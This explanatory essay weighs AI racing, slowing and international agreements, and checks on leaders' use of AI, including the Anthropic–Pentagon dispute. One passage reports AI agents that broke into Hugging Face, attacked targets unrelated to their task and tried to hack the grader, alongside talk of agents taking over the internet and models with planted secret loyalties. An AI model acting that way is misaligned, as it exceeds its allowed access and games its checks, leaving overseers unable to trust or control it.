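A democratic lead in AI is much more useful to other countries than to people living under an authoritarian government, because military strength is relative. A Chinese AI that could find weaknesses in American power grids would be less dangerous if a better American one had already found and fixed them. A lead could also give democracies time to make their own AI safer, if they chose to use it that way. For people living under an authoritarian government, a 12 to 24 month lead would at best delay the most dangerous tools of repression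 by a year or two.

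## Racing, slowing down and negotiating

A democracy that leads in AI could use the time to make its systems safer, but each month it does so may let an authoritarian rival catch up by a month. Hurrying to stay ahead makes it more likely that somebody builds an AI nobody can control, which would be as dangerous to free countries as to dictatorships.

People who want to race and people who want to slow down often fear the same two outcomes. They disagree about how likely each one is and how bad it would be.

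### A worked example

Suppose, with invented numbers, that uncontrolled AI would do 100 units of harm. If the democracies race, there is a 20 percent chance of uncontrolled AI. If that is avoided, there is a 10 percent chance that an authoritarian government ends up controlling the most powerful AI. If the democracies slow down, the first chance falls to 14 percent and the second rises to 18 percent.

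The second chance applies only if the first disaster doesn't happen. Racing therefore gives an overall chance of authoritarian control of 10 percent of 80 percent, or 8 percent. For slowing, it is 18 percent of 86 percent, or about 15.5 percent. The expected losses depend on how bad authoritarian control would be:

| Cost of authoritarian control | Expected loss from racing | Expected loss from slowing |
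|---|---|---|
| 60 | 24.8 | 23.3 |
| 80 | 26.4 | 26.4 |
| 100 | 28.0 | 29.5 |

The better choice changes when the harm assigned to a world under a dictator's AI is about 80. Two people could agree about every probability and still disagree about what to do if only one of them thinks that world would be a little better than one under an AI nobody controls.

The answer is even more sensitive to the chance of uncontrolled AI. Suppose slowing always removes 30 percent of that risk, as in the example, and the chances of authoritarian control stay at 10 and 18 percent.

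| Chance of uncontrolled AI if racing | Slowing is better if authoritarian control costs less than |
|---|---|
| 5 percent | 19 |
| 10 percent | 39 |
| 20 percent | 80 |
| 50 percent | 224 |

Someone who thinks alignment is nearly solved should usually race, but someone who gives it a 50% chance of success should slow down, even if a dictator's AI would be twice as bad as an uncontrolled one.

### Evidence for each number

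Expert estimates of the risk of uncontrolled AI vary widely. In a 2023 survey of more than 2,700 AI researchers, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad was 5 to 10 percent, depending on the question's wording.

More direct evidence came in the summer of 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei writes that the agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system that graded their work. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents with similar flaws could take over the entire internet. OpenAI has since notified more than 100 organisations of misbehaviour by its agents, according to Parrack. A leading lab has already lost control of its agents for a time, but we can't tell from this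 how likely a much stronger AI would be to escape for good.

There is less evidence about how much slowing down would help. Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, because researchers can now study models that actually deceive and cheat. He writes that doing this with 2023 models would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), the forecaster Eli Lifland argues that making the risk very small would take many years. Nobody has measured how much a year of research improves safety. Slowing down would also help less if China kept going, because a Chinese lab could lose control of its AI too. If slowing down reduced the risk only from 20 to 17 percent, racing would be better whenever the harm from authoritarian control was greater than about 43.

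The estimate that the chance of authoritarian control would rise from 10 to 18 percent may be too pessimistic. Parrack argues that America's main advantage is its ninefold lead in compute, and that its lead of a few months in research matters less. A leading American lab has about 3.5 times as much compute as a Chinese competitor, which Parrack thinks would let it do research about 1.9 times as fast if their AIs were equally good. The speedup is less than 3.5 times because some experiments have to wait for the results of others. The American lab could therefore slow down for a while and still keep up. If China put half its compute into research, the United States could match that amount and have 17 times as much compute left as China to run AI in its economy and armed forces.

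Slowing down may also delay progress less than it seems to. According to Parrack, failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have delayed OpenAI by weeks to months, and a steadier pace might have avoided some of that. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that ordinary safety rules would set the United States back perhaps 1 or 2 percent, compared with its tenfold advantage in compute. If slowing down raised the chance of authoritarian control only to 14 percent, it would be the better choice even if authoritarian control were somewhat worse than uncontrolled AI.

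How bad authoritarian control would be is partly a moral judgement, but it also depends on how long it would last and how many people would live under it. On a scale where human extinction is 100, a dictatorship that covered one country and ended after 50 years would rate far below 80. One that covered the world and never ended might rate above 100, if its subjects' lives were bad enough. The obstacles to permanent rule are therefore a reason to give authoritarian control a lower rating, and so to slow down.

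The example also leaves out the chance that a democratic leader uses AI to escape democratic control. Running the race in secret, as a military emergency, would probably make that more likely.

### A coalition that stays ahead

In 2024 Amodei proposed an entente of democracies that would build powerful AI quickly, use it to become militarily superior, and offer to share its benefits with countries that supported them. As more countries joined, the remaining adversaries would eventually do better by accepting the same bargain than by fighting. Amodei hoped this might lead to an "eternal 1991", with democracies permanently as dominant as they were when the Soviet Union collapsed.

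The best argument for this strategy is that only a country with a comfortable lead has time to be careful. In *The free world must prevail*, part of Situational Awareness, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that the greatest danger comes from a tight race, in which each side abandons caution for fear of the other. On this view, the leading country can use each month of its lead to work on safety. The strategy also doesn't require anyone to trust the Communist Party.

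Amodei compared the offer to Atoms for Peace, an American programme of the 1950s that shared civilian nuclear technology. That precedent is not entirely encouraging, because Iran's nuclear programme began with a research reactor that the United States supplied through Atoms for Peace. The same AI can run a hospital or a police database, so the coalition would have to decide what to share with its less democratic partners.

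Max Tegmark's reply, *The Hopium Wars: the AGI Entente Delusion*, rests on the prediction that companies will learn how to build AGI before they learn how to control it. An arms race leaves the winner better off than the loser, but Tegmark calls this a "suicide race", in which both sides lose heavily if either one finishes. He thinks a coalition that builds quickly would virtually guarantee that China did the same, and that both would neglect safety. On this view, uncontrolled AI is so likely that it hardly matters who is ahead.

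Tegmark would have countries develop "tool AI", meaning controllable AI that helps with specific goals. Each country would set safety standards in its own interest, as it does for medicines and aircraft, and developers could release AGI only after showing that the risk was below a numerical limit. China would have a selfish reason to agree, since an AI that escaped control would threaten the Chinese Communist Party too. The United States and China could then press other countries to adopt similar standards.

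Tegmark's plan is a reasonable answer to the problem of uncontrolled AI, although tool AI is hard to separate from other AI because the general-purpose models that scientists use in 2026 can also plan, write software and break into computers. The plan is a much weaker answer to the worry about authoritarian leaders. Obedient surveillance systems and obedient robot soldiers are both tool AI, so a ruler would be allowed to have them if they met the safety standards.

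### Slowing by the length of the lead

By September 2026, Amodei wanted the industry to slow down. The Hugging Face incident and signs that AI was speeding up its own development had convinced him. His plan, which he calls "pacing the frontier", is to limit how fast AI's capabilities improve so that safety work can keep up. Under the plan, AI companies would admit outside evaluators, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and speed limits, and democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

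The second step needs government help, partly because competition law restricts agreements between rivals. In July, more than 1,300 of the companies' employees called on the US government to build the capacity to control the pace of automated AI research through international coordination, according to IFP, a Washington think tank. Experts told Fortune (2026) that no company could credibly slow down alone, because it would fall behind less cautious competitors.

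Amodei argues that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party. If they slow down more than that, those projects might pull ahead. He expects them to take the alignment risks that American companies are trying to avoid.

Dan Wang estimates the democracies' lead over China at six to nine months, which is shorter than the year or two that Amodei thinks would greatly reduce the risk. To get more time, democracies would have to widen their lead first, which is one reason Amodei insists on chip controls, or persuade China to slow down as well. If they used up their whole lead, the two sides would be level just as AI became most dangerous, which is the tight race Aschenbrenner fears.

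In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei turned the idea into proposals for legislation. One is a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company can use a significantly better model to improve its successors. Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, estimates that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. The estimate generously assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. If it continued, it would delay the same milestones by about two and four weeks. These are uncertain estimates from a model, but they suggest that the proposal would use up much of the lead while delaying the milestones by well under a year.

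Lifland would go further and have the United States pause AI research as soon as possible, both to gain time and to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. If China insisted on racing, American companies would resume work, but only as fast as needed to stay ahead. Amodei rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". He believes that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that AI has great benefits, and that companies can build it safely.

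Others think even Amodei's version is too slow. In *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (Leavy, 2026), Elliot Leavy argues that a country can win either by reaching superintelligence first or by supplying the open models that everyone else builds on. China already leads in open models, and people downloaded Alibaba's Qwen three billion times in six months. Amodei wants developers to be able to withdraw a dangerous model, which is impossible once anyone can download it. Amodei's plan could therefore discourage American open models while much of the developing world comes to rely on Chinese ones.

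Leavy is right that influence abroad depends on more than having the best model, as the censorship built into Chinese models shows. But a popular open model doesn't let its maker dominate other countries, and the strongest argument for pacing is about a few far more capable systems. A government could require tests for those systems and exempt weaker open models. Pacing would suit Anthropic in one respect, since Amodei writes that coordination would let companies slow down "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

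### How a race looks from the other side

A country that arms itself out of fear can frighten its neighbours into doing the same, which leaves everyone less safe. Political scientists call this the security dilemma. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* criticises Amodei for ignoring it and argues that his hostility toward China makes the danger he describes more likely.

China's commerce ministry described Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* as further proof that the United States was seeking "technological hegemony in AI", rather than as an offer to slow down together, Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, complained that Amodei accepts the need to cooperate with China while trying to restrict its chips and widen the American lead. Xiao Qian, a researcher at Tsinghua University,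 pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open models. The Global Times, a party newspaper, gathered these comments, so they are hardly independent of the government, but they are good evidence of how officials want people to see the plan.

A very large lead could be dangerous for a different reason. Bauschard cites a 2025 report in which FP Analytics warned that if Beijing thought American companies were close to AGI, it might act against Taiwan or try to disrupt the American project before the advantage became permanent. Bauschard also sees a contradiction in Amodei's essay, where he warns that AI may escape human control but treats a Chinese AI as a weapon Beijing would control. Amodei does mention both possibilities, and could answer that he fears both. Still, the more likely a Chinese AI is to escape, the less reason China has to race, which gives the two countries something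 to negotiate about.

In a 2018 paper with Stephen Cave, the Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned that talk of an AI race could make conflict more likely and encourage developers to cut corners. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), he questioned whether China was racing to build superintelligence at all. The Chinese Communist Party seemed surprised by DeepSeek's success that year, which supports his doubt.

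American companies have also had reasons to promote the idea of an AI race. The day after attending President Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, ran a full-page newspaper advertisement that said "America Must Win the AI War". Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how he and other executives had promoted this idea for years and how investor Marc Andreessen used it to oppose safety regulation.

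American rhetoric is only part of the reason China is competing. In 2017, seven years before Amodei proposed the entente, China's government published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. Gentler language from American executives might make an agreement easier, but China would probably compete anyway.

### Threatening sabotage

Two months after his advertisement, Wang published *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) with the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks and the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. The paper warns against seeking outright AI dominance and argues that countries can deter each other from trying by threatening to sabotage any project that gets too close. It calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

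A rival's superintelligence would threaten a country whether or not the rival controlled it, so the country would have a strong reason to stop the project. The country could start with covert operations to spoil training runs, move on to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, bomb the datacenters. If each side knew the other could do this, neither would gain by trying to build superintelligence alone. Hendrycks and colleagues think the leading AI powers are already in this situation. To keep it stable, they recommend that governments make clear what would provoke an attack, put datacenters far from cities and let rivals see more of what happens inside them.

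MAIM doesn't require trust or shared values. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that it could even stop a race from starting, because the threat slows both sides. But the paper also warns that the situation would be dangerously unstable if the leading projects became very hard to hack, because a missile attack would be the only remaining threat. The security measures that protect a model's weights from theft would also keep saboteurs out.

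Each side would also have to know when the other was close to building a dangerous AI. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) concludes that the arrangement is stable only if both sides can see enough of what the other is doing and can do enough damage to it. A new uranium enrichment plant can be recognised from the outside, but a better training method could turn a very good AI into a dangerous one inside the same building. A government might therefore attack too late, or attack a project that was years from success.

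The historical examples are of limited help. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* lists the sabotage of nuclear programmes in Nazi Germany, Iran and North Korea, none of which could have retaliated as China or the United States could. In the early 1960s, American officials seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme but held back, and China tested a bomb in 1964.

Even if MAIM worked perfectly, it would protect countries from each other but do little for a dictator's subjects, since a ruler can repress them with AI far less capable than superintelligence.

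### One project for several democracies

Another way to avoid putting AGI in one government's hands is for a coalition of democracies to build it together. Forethought's report *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) explores this option using the example of Intelsat, the organisation that built the first global system of communications satellites. Eleven countries signed its founding agreements in August 1964. The United States held a 61 percent share at first, which fell as others joined. Intelsat worked, and both the United States and its allies gained from it. The Soviet Union stayed out and set up a competitor, but China joined in 1977.

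A joint project could reduce both dangers in the worked example. If the leading companies of several democracies worked together, they would no longer have to race each other and would have more compute than any rival. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan all control parts of the chip supply chain, so they could bargain for real influence.

The structure also addresses the danger that one president could give orders to the first AGI project, which a race between nations makes worse. Forethought thinks such a project could become powerful enough to rule the world. If several governments held votes, and perhaps each held part of the cryptographic key needed to run the model, a leader who wanted to misuse the AI would have to persuade or defeat the others.

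The objections are mostly practical. Members would argue about money and access, and every extra government would give spies another way in. The United States is far ahead of its allies and might see no reason to share control, or might insist on a majority of the votes, which would make the protection much weaker. Members could also become less democratic after joining. Intelsat is a limited precedent, because no member could have used its satellites to overthrow the others. China would probably see the project as the entente under another name, unless it could realistically join or at least share in the benefits.

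### What an agreement would have to verify

An agreement with China could be better than racing or slowing down alone. Suppose both sides slowed down, so that the chance of uncontrolled AI was 14 percent and the chance of authoritarian control stayed at 10 percent. The expected loss would be 19.2 if authoritarian control counted as a loss of 60, and 22.6 if it counted as a loss of 100. In each case, this is lower than the expected loss from racing or from slowing down alone.

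China might cheat, though. Suppose undetected cheating would raise the chance of authoritarian control to 30 percent. If authoritarian control did 100 units of harm, the agreement would still be better than racing as long as the chance of undetected cheating was below about 31 percent, so verification would have to be good but not perfect.

Inspectors would need to find out how many advanced chips each country has, where they are, and whether either country has a secret datacenter. They would also need to determine whether the declared chips are training new models or just running old ones. If the agreement allowed some training, inspectors would have to check that new models had passed the agreed tests, which could mean letting a rival's experts see the models.

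Large datacenters are the easiest to find. A site with 100,000 H100 chips needs roughly 140 megawatts, enough to power more than 100,000 American homes, and its cooling equipment is visible from space. A thousand chips need only about 1.4 megawatts and could fit in an ordinary commercial building. Inspectors could also count chips as they left the few factories that make them. They would need access to China's factories as well as TSMC's, and would have to account for chips already smuggled in.

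*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, proposes continuous on-site inspection to learn what the chips are doing. It compares this with American slaughterhouses, which can't operate unless a government inspector is present. Inspectors would measure the power the chips use, the heat they give off and the data that passes between them. These measurements give clues about what the chips are doing without revealing the model, so both sides should find them easier to accept.

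The treaty would also allow limits on the connections between chips. Thousands of chips that train one model together have to keep exchanging updates to it, whereas chips that answer users' questions can work in small groups and send out only text. Suppose a model has a trillion parameters and each update is two terabytes. If the connection between groups of chips carried only 100 megabytes per second, each exchange would take over five hours, and a training run with 100,000 exchanges would take 63 years. The same connection could carry answers to thousands of users at once.

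But better methods could get around this limit. In 2023, Google DeepMind researchers described a way to train a language model with 500 times less communication. If it worked as well at this scale, the 63 years would shrink to about six weeks. Also, much of today's training consists of a model attempting problems over and over, which looks a lot like ordinary use.

Inspectors would also have to watch for smaller amounts of compute. If the compute needed to train a given model keeps falling fourfold a year, a model that takes 100,000 chips today would take about 1,600 in three years. An agreement based on counting chips would have to tighten its limits regularly or restrict research into better methods, which is much harder to monitor. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) discusses these problems and the difficulty of defining an "AI chip", and identifies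 tools that engineers would have to start developing early to have ready in time.

Verifying an agreement matters more with an authoritarian government, because its engineers and journalists are less free to expose cheating. The United States has kept secret weapons programmes too, so China would also have reason to demand inspections.

Experience with the Soviet Union shows how much inspections matter. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which had no inspections, and then secretly built up a germ weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the United States and the Soviet Union each stationed inspectors outside one of the other's missile factories, and together they destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles. That treaty ended in 2019, after the United States accused Russia of secretly developing a banned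 missile. Copies of an AI model are also much harder to count than missiles.

China would need a reason to sign an agreement. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib, 2026) argues that China will never accept one that keeps it permanently in second place, and that the United States should threaten to hold back Chinese AI to get a deal that binds both countries. Amodei wants to seek coordination while "holding the line on export controls". If the United States keeps the controls whatever China does, they give China no reason to agree. But if it relaxes them and China then cheats, the American lead will be harder to recover. A compromise might be to relax them in stages as inspections prove reliable.

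Anthropic says a meaningful pause would need several leading labs in several countries to stop under the same conditions, with each able to check on the others. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic is sounding the alarm on the next generation of AI* calls this an extremely complex form of arms control and doubts there is enough time for it.

### The US–China dialogue

The United States and China took a much smaller step after Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, when they announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official statements, which are nearly identical except that the American one calls AI "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term. The White House promised the next session "by November 2026", and China "in November".

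Some people compared the channel to the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to justify using it, or what each side would have to tell the other. Either side could also refuse to answer, as China's defence minister did when his American counterpart called after an American fighter jet shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023.

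On 10 November, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the US and China to share their best methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in control of the technology, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Such exchanges could reduce accidents without either side giving up its lead. But a government that learns to make AI more reliable can also use that knowledge in its security services.

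Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer coordination against AI's security risks and for AI to always remain under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). The next day, Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In places, he described a narrower commitment that ruled out autonomous AI only for "major military actions", which would still allow drones to choose their own targets in a smaller fight. He described no means of checking compliance.

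The United States had announced its limits on Chinese companies' remote use of chips three days before the meeting. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expected the limits to test the improvement in relations. Bessent saw no conflict, and said American labs needed to keep their lead to defend against dangerous Chinese models. There seems to be no public report that the promised November session of the dialogue took place.

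The dialogue could still help prepare for something more ambitious. IFP recommends using it to write joint guidelines for periods when AI's capabilities are growing quickly, and to get verification tools ready in case the two governments later want a binding agreement. Nothing the governments have announced so far covers how either uses AI on its own citizens. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

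## Limiting what democratic leaders can do with AI

Export controls, a lead in research and an agreement with China could affect which country gets AGI first, but none of them would limit what that country's leader did with it. If an American president used AGI so that the courts, Congress and voters could no longer check him or her, Americans would end up with an unaccountable ruler after all, and so would the allies who had relied on them.

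In the example about racing, which used invented numbers, there was a 72 percent chance that a democracy would control the most powerful AI and an 8 percent chance that an authoritarian government would. If the democracy's leader then used the AI to stay in power unlawfully in one case out of ten, that would add 7.2 percentage points of risk, nearly as much as the danger from abroad. Halving this domestic risk would do as much good as cutting the foreign one from 8 to 4.4 percent, if the two outcomes were equally bad.

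### Democratic decline and how V-Dem measures it

One in ten is a guess, but the chance is presumably higher where the limits on leaders are already weakening. V-Dem estimates that the average person in the world had about as much democracy in 2025 as in 1978.

The 24 percent fall that cost the United States its place among the liberal democracies is in V-Dem's liberal democracy index, which runs from 0 to 1. A statistical model corrects for some experts being stricter than others, and V-Dem then combines two scores. One is for elections, which V-Dem raises to the power 1.585 to get E. The other, L, is for civil liberties and for how well the courts and the legislature restrain the government. The index is

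0.25E + 0.25L + 0.5EL

Because of the last term, good elections raise the index less where little restrains the winner. If a country's election score stays at 0.8 while L falls from 0.9 to 0.6, the index falls from 0.72 to 0.54, or by 25 percent. V-Dem found a similar pattern in the United States, where Congress's restraint became much weaker and civil liberties weakened, but elections changed little.

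Some political scientists distrust such scores. In *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (2024), Andrew Little and Anne Meng looked at signs that depend less on experts' opinions, such as how often governments lose elections and whether leaders respect term limits. They found little evidence of a worldwide decline in democracy over the previous decade and suggested that experts might have become more pessimistic. V-Dem's researchers replied that such signs miss subtler damage, such as pressure on judges and broadcasters, and that they found no evidence of growing pessimism among experts.

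The American score also depends partly on scholars' judgements of a president whom many of them oppose. Freedom House, which uses a different method, still rates the country as free. But halving V-Dem's figure for these reasons would still leave a 12 percent fall in a single year.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 Anthropic tried to keep two limits on how the US military could use its AI, Claude. According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the military allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons select and kill people without a human decision.

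In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop all but two. Amodei argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that existing law did not anticipate what AI could do with information about Americans.

On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would declare the company a risk to the military's supply chain, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. These threats are hard to reconcile, because they imply that Claude is both too dangerous to use and essential to the military.

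Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, even on work unrelated to defence. On 3 March Hegseth formally designated the company a supply chain risk. The next morning the official who had written the justification emailed Amodei about a draft contract, saying, "I think we are very close here."

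Hegseth said the military would follow the law and shouldn't also need a supplier's permission. His demand doesn't show that he planned to spy on Americans or let machines decide whom to kill.

### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had used two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it. The law in her case covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a military system, but she found that Anthropic did not fit this description. The company could not see the Pentagon's questions to Claude, and could not change or shut down a model once the military was running it. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI whose inner workings are obscure. Lin also blocked President Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors, according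 to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) explains that the 2018 law in that case covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to deny its function. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that this definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it." Anthropic's inability to change a model already in use didn't decide the case, because the military would need new versions and Anthropic would train them.

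The two courts applied different definitions, so they could both be right about the statutes. They disagreed more directly about motive. Lin concluded that the government was punishing Anthropic for its criticism, while Katsas found that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing a contract term. At a hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao, who sided with Katsas, had called AI "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Every frontier model is a black box, so this can't explain why the Pentagon excluded only one company.

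Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" to mean deceptive, subversive acts, and thought the law did not cover a contractor that openly enforced its own terms. She warned that any company that replaced Anthropic would also have to accept the defence secretary's demands or risk the same label.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse thinks the court will probably agree to rehear it, because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). The case was still open in November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department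 of War*). In the meantime, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its supply chain.

### Whether a company should set the limits

The main argument for the Pentagon is that a private company should not set limits for an elected government. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank with close ties to President Trump, filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the Washington case. In its summary of the brief, *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, the institute argues that decisions about war belong to officials who answer to the president and the public, and that a supplier that can withhold vital technology creates a risk even if it intends no harm.

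The Pentagon was worried partly because, according to one official, Anthropic had told the military to call for permission in real time if it needed an exception to one of the two limits. It was also worried because an Anthropic executive had asked a contractor about Claude's part in the operation that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Anthropic suggested this was a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use.

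The argument has force because nobody elected Amodei, and a chief executive with worse intentions could use the same leverage to get favours from the government or help a friend stay in office. But declining to sell something is different from commanding an army. Lin accepted that the Pentagon could choose another supplier, Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many, and Anthropic offered to help with the switch. A refusal would amount to a veto only if the company had no serious competitors or they all refused too.

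The same competition makes a company's terms a weak safeguard. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. Anthropic's limits were also only contractual promises, and it had no technical means of enforcing them. The surveillance limit protected only Americans.

Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI will soon be too capable to entrust fully to either governments or companies. An elected legislature has a much better claim to set the rules than he does, but Congress has so far left most of them undecided.

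### Laws against surveillance and propaganda

Congress could ban certain government uses of AI and let the courts enforce the ban. Amodei proposes banning fully autonomous weapons inside the United States, including for police, and closing the "data broker loophole". The Supreme Court ruled in 2018 that police generally need a warrant to get a person's location history from a phone company, but the loophole lets agencies buy similar data from commercial brokers without a warrant. In April 2024 the House of Representatives passed a bill to stop most of these purchases, but the Senate never voted on it.

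Such data used to be less dangerous because people had to read it. By the rough calculation used earlier for a country of 1.4 billion people, AI running on a little over 300 H100 chips could read every private message in the United States.

American law is vaguer about propaganda. Spending laws forbid agencies to use public money for propaganda that Congress hasn't authorised, but the office that investigates breaches can do little more than report them. A stronger law would have to distinguish propaganda from the ordinary persuasion every elected government uses.

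A government can get around a ban by interpreting it in secret. From 2006 the National Security Agency collected the phone records of millions of Americans under a law about business records, with the approval of a court that met in private. The public learned the details in 2013 because Edward Snowden, a contractor, leaked them. In 2015 an appeals court ruled that the law had never authorised the programme.

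### Requiring several people to agree

Forethought recommends that no single person direct enough military AI to stage a coup. One way to enforce this is to give each of several officials part of the cryptographic key that unlocks a system.

Suppose five officials each hold part of the key, and each has a 30 percent chance of going along with an unlawful order. If any one of them could unlock the system, the leader would succeed 83 percent of the time. If three had to agree, this would fall to 16 percent, and if all five had to agree, to about 0.2 percent. But requiring all five would also make legitimate orders more likely to fail. If each official had a 5 percent chance of being unreachable in a real emergency, a legitimate order would fail 23 percent of the time, compared with about 0.1 percent if three were enough.

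These figures assume the officials decide independently. A president who could appoint and dismiss all five would choose people who agreed with him, so at least some would have to come from Congress, the courts or the other party. Amodei suggests that the judiciary or a legal review panel could hold an "off switch" for autonomous weapons.

No democracy is known to govern its most powerful AI this way, and the United States only partly governs its nuclear weapons this way. Two officers have to act together to launch a missile, but the president alone can order the launch. The usual reason given for this is that there may be only minutes to respond to an attack. Generals could make the same argument about AI weapons, but it is much weaker for domestic surveillance or for changing whose orders a model follows, because waiting a day would do little harm in those cases.

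### AI that refuses unlawful orders

Soldiers have a duty to refuse clearly unlawful orders, and developers could train AI to do the same. *Law-Following AI* (2025), by the legal scholar Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, argues that AI agents should refuse to break the law for the people they work for. Forethought would apply this to AI companies as well, so that an AI doing research would refuse to plant a secret loyalty in its successor, even if the chief executive ordered it.

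The hard part is deciding who determines what is lawful. In February 2025 President Trump signed an order that makes his and the attorney general's interpretations of the law binding on executive branch employees. If AI replaced those employees and followed the same rule, it would rarely refuse him. Government lawyers can also be very willing to approve what officials want to do. In 2002 the Justice Department advised the CIA that waterboarding a prisoner would not be torture.

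An AI that relied on its own reading of the law would have the opposite problem, because the company that trained it would be deciding what an elected government could do. A reasonable compromise would be for the AI to obey court rulings, refuse orders that no honest lawyer could defend, such as an order to cancel an election, and refer doubtful cases to someone outside the chain of command. This wouldn't stop a leader who first got the legislature to change the law.

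Developers already train models to refuse some requests of this kind, but in Andrew Hall's test nearly all the models helped when the work looked like routine programming. The appeals court's ruling may also discourage companies from going further. If a supplier can be a security risk because it shapes a product that might not do what the Pentagon wants, whatever its motive, then so could a company that trains its model to refuse unlawful orders. Katsas wrote of the danger of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly". Congress could remove the doubt by requiring military AI to refuse clearly unlawful orders, since a model that refused them would then be working as specified.

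### Audits and evaluators inside the labs

Training an AI to obey the law would not be enough if it also had a secret loyalty. Forethought therefore wants independent experts to inspect the model, its training data and the code that trained it. It also wants security strong enough that even senior executives can't access a version of the model that lacks safeguards. Outside tests have mostly failed to find planted loyalties, so auditors would need to work inside the company.

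A few AI companies now give outside evaluators access, as Amodei proposed in his plan to pace frontier AI development. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, have the same sort of access as its employees. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations that let it redact confidential information and ask for delays in publication.

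These evaluators mostly look for dangerous abilities and for AI that misbehaves on its own. An evaluator with an employee's access might also notice a chief executive making strange requests. But the companies can end the arrangements, and an executive could work secretly on a system the evaluators never saw. A government could also classify a project and admit only people it approved, which would remove outside evaluators just when a president was most involved.

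### Wider access to capable AI

Forethought recommends that developers share their most capable systems with several independent institutions, so that no leader has exclusive access to the best AI. If Congress, the courts and opposition parties had the same AI as the president, they could use it to find weaknesses in his legal arguments or detect an attack on their computers.

Amodei would extend this to ordinary people. Anyone facing government action, such as a prosecution or a regulatory case, would have a right to AI at least as capable as the AI used against them. He suggests that Congress or the courts could base this right on existing rights to a lawyer and to fair procedure.

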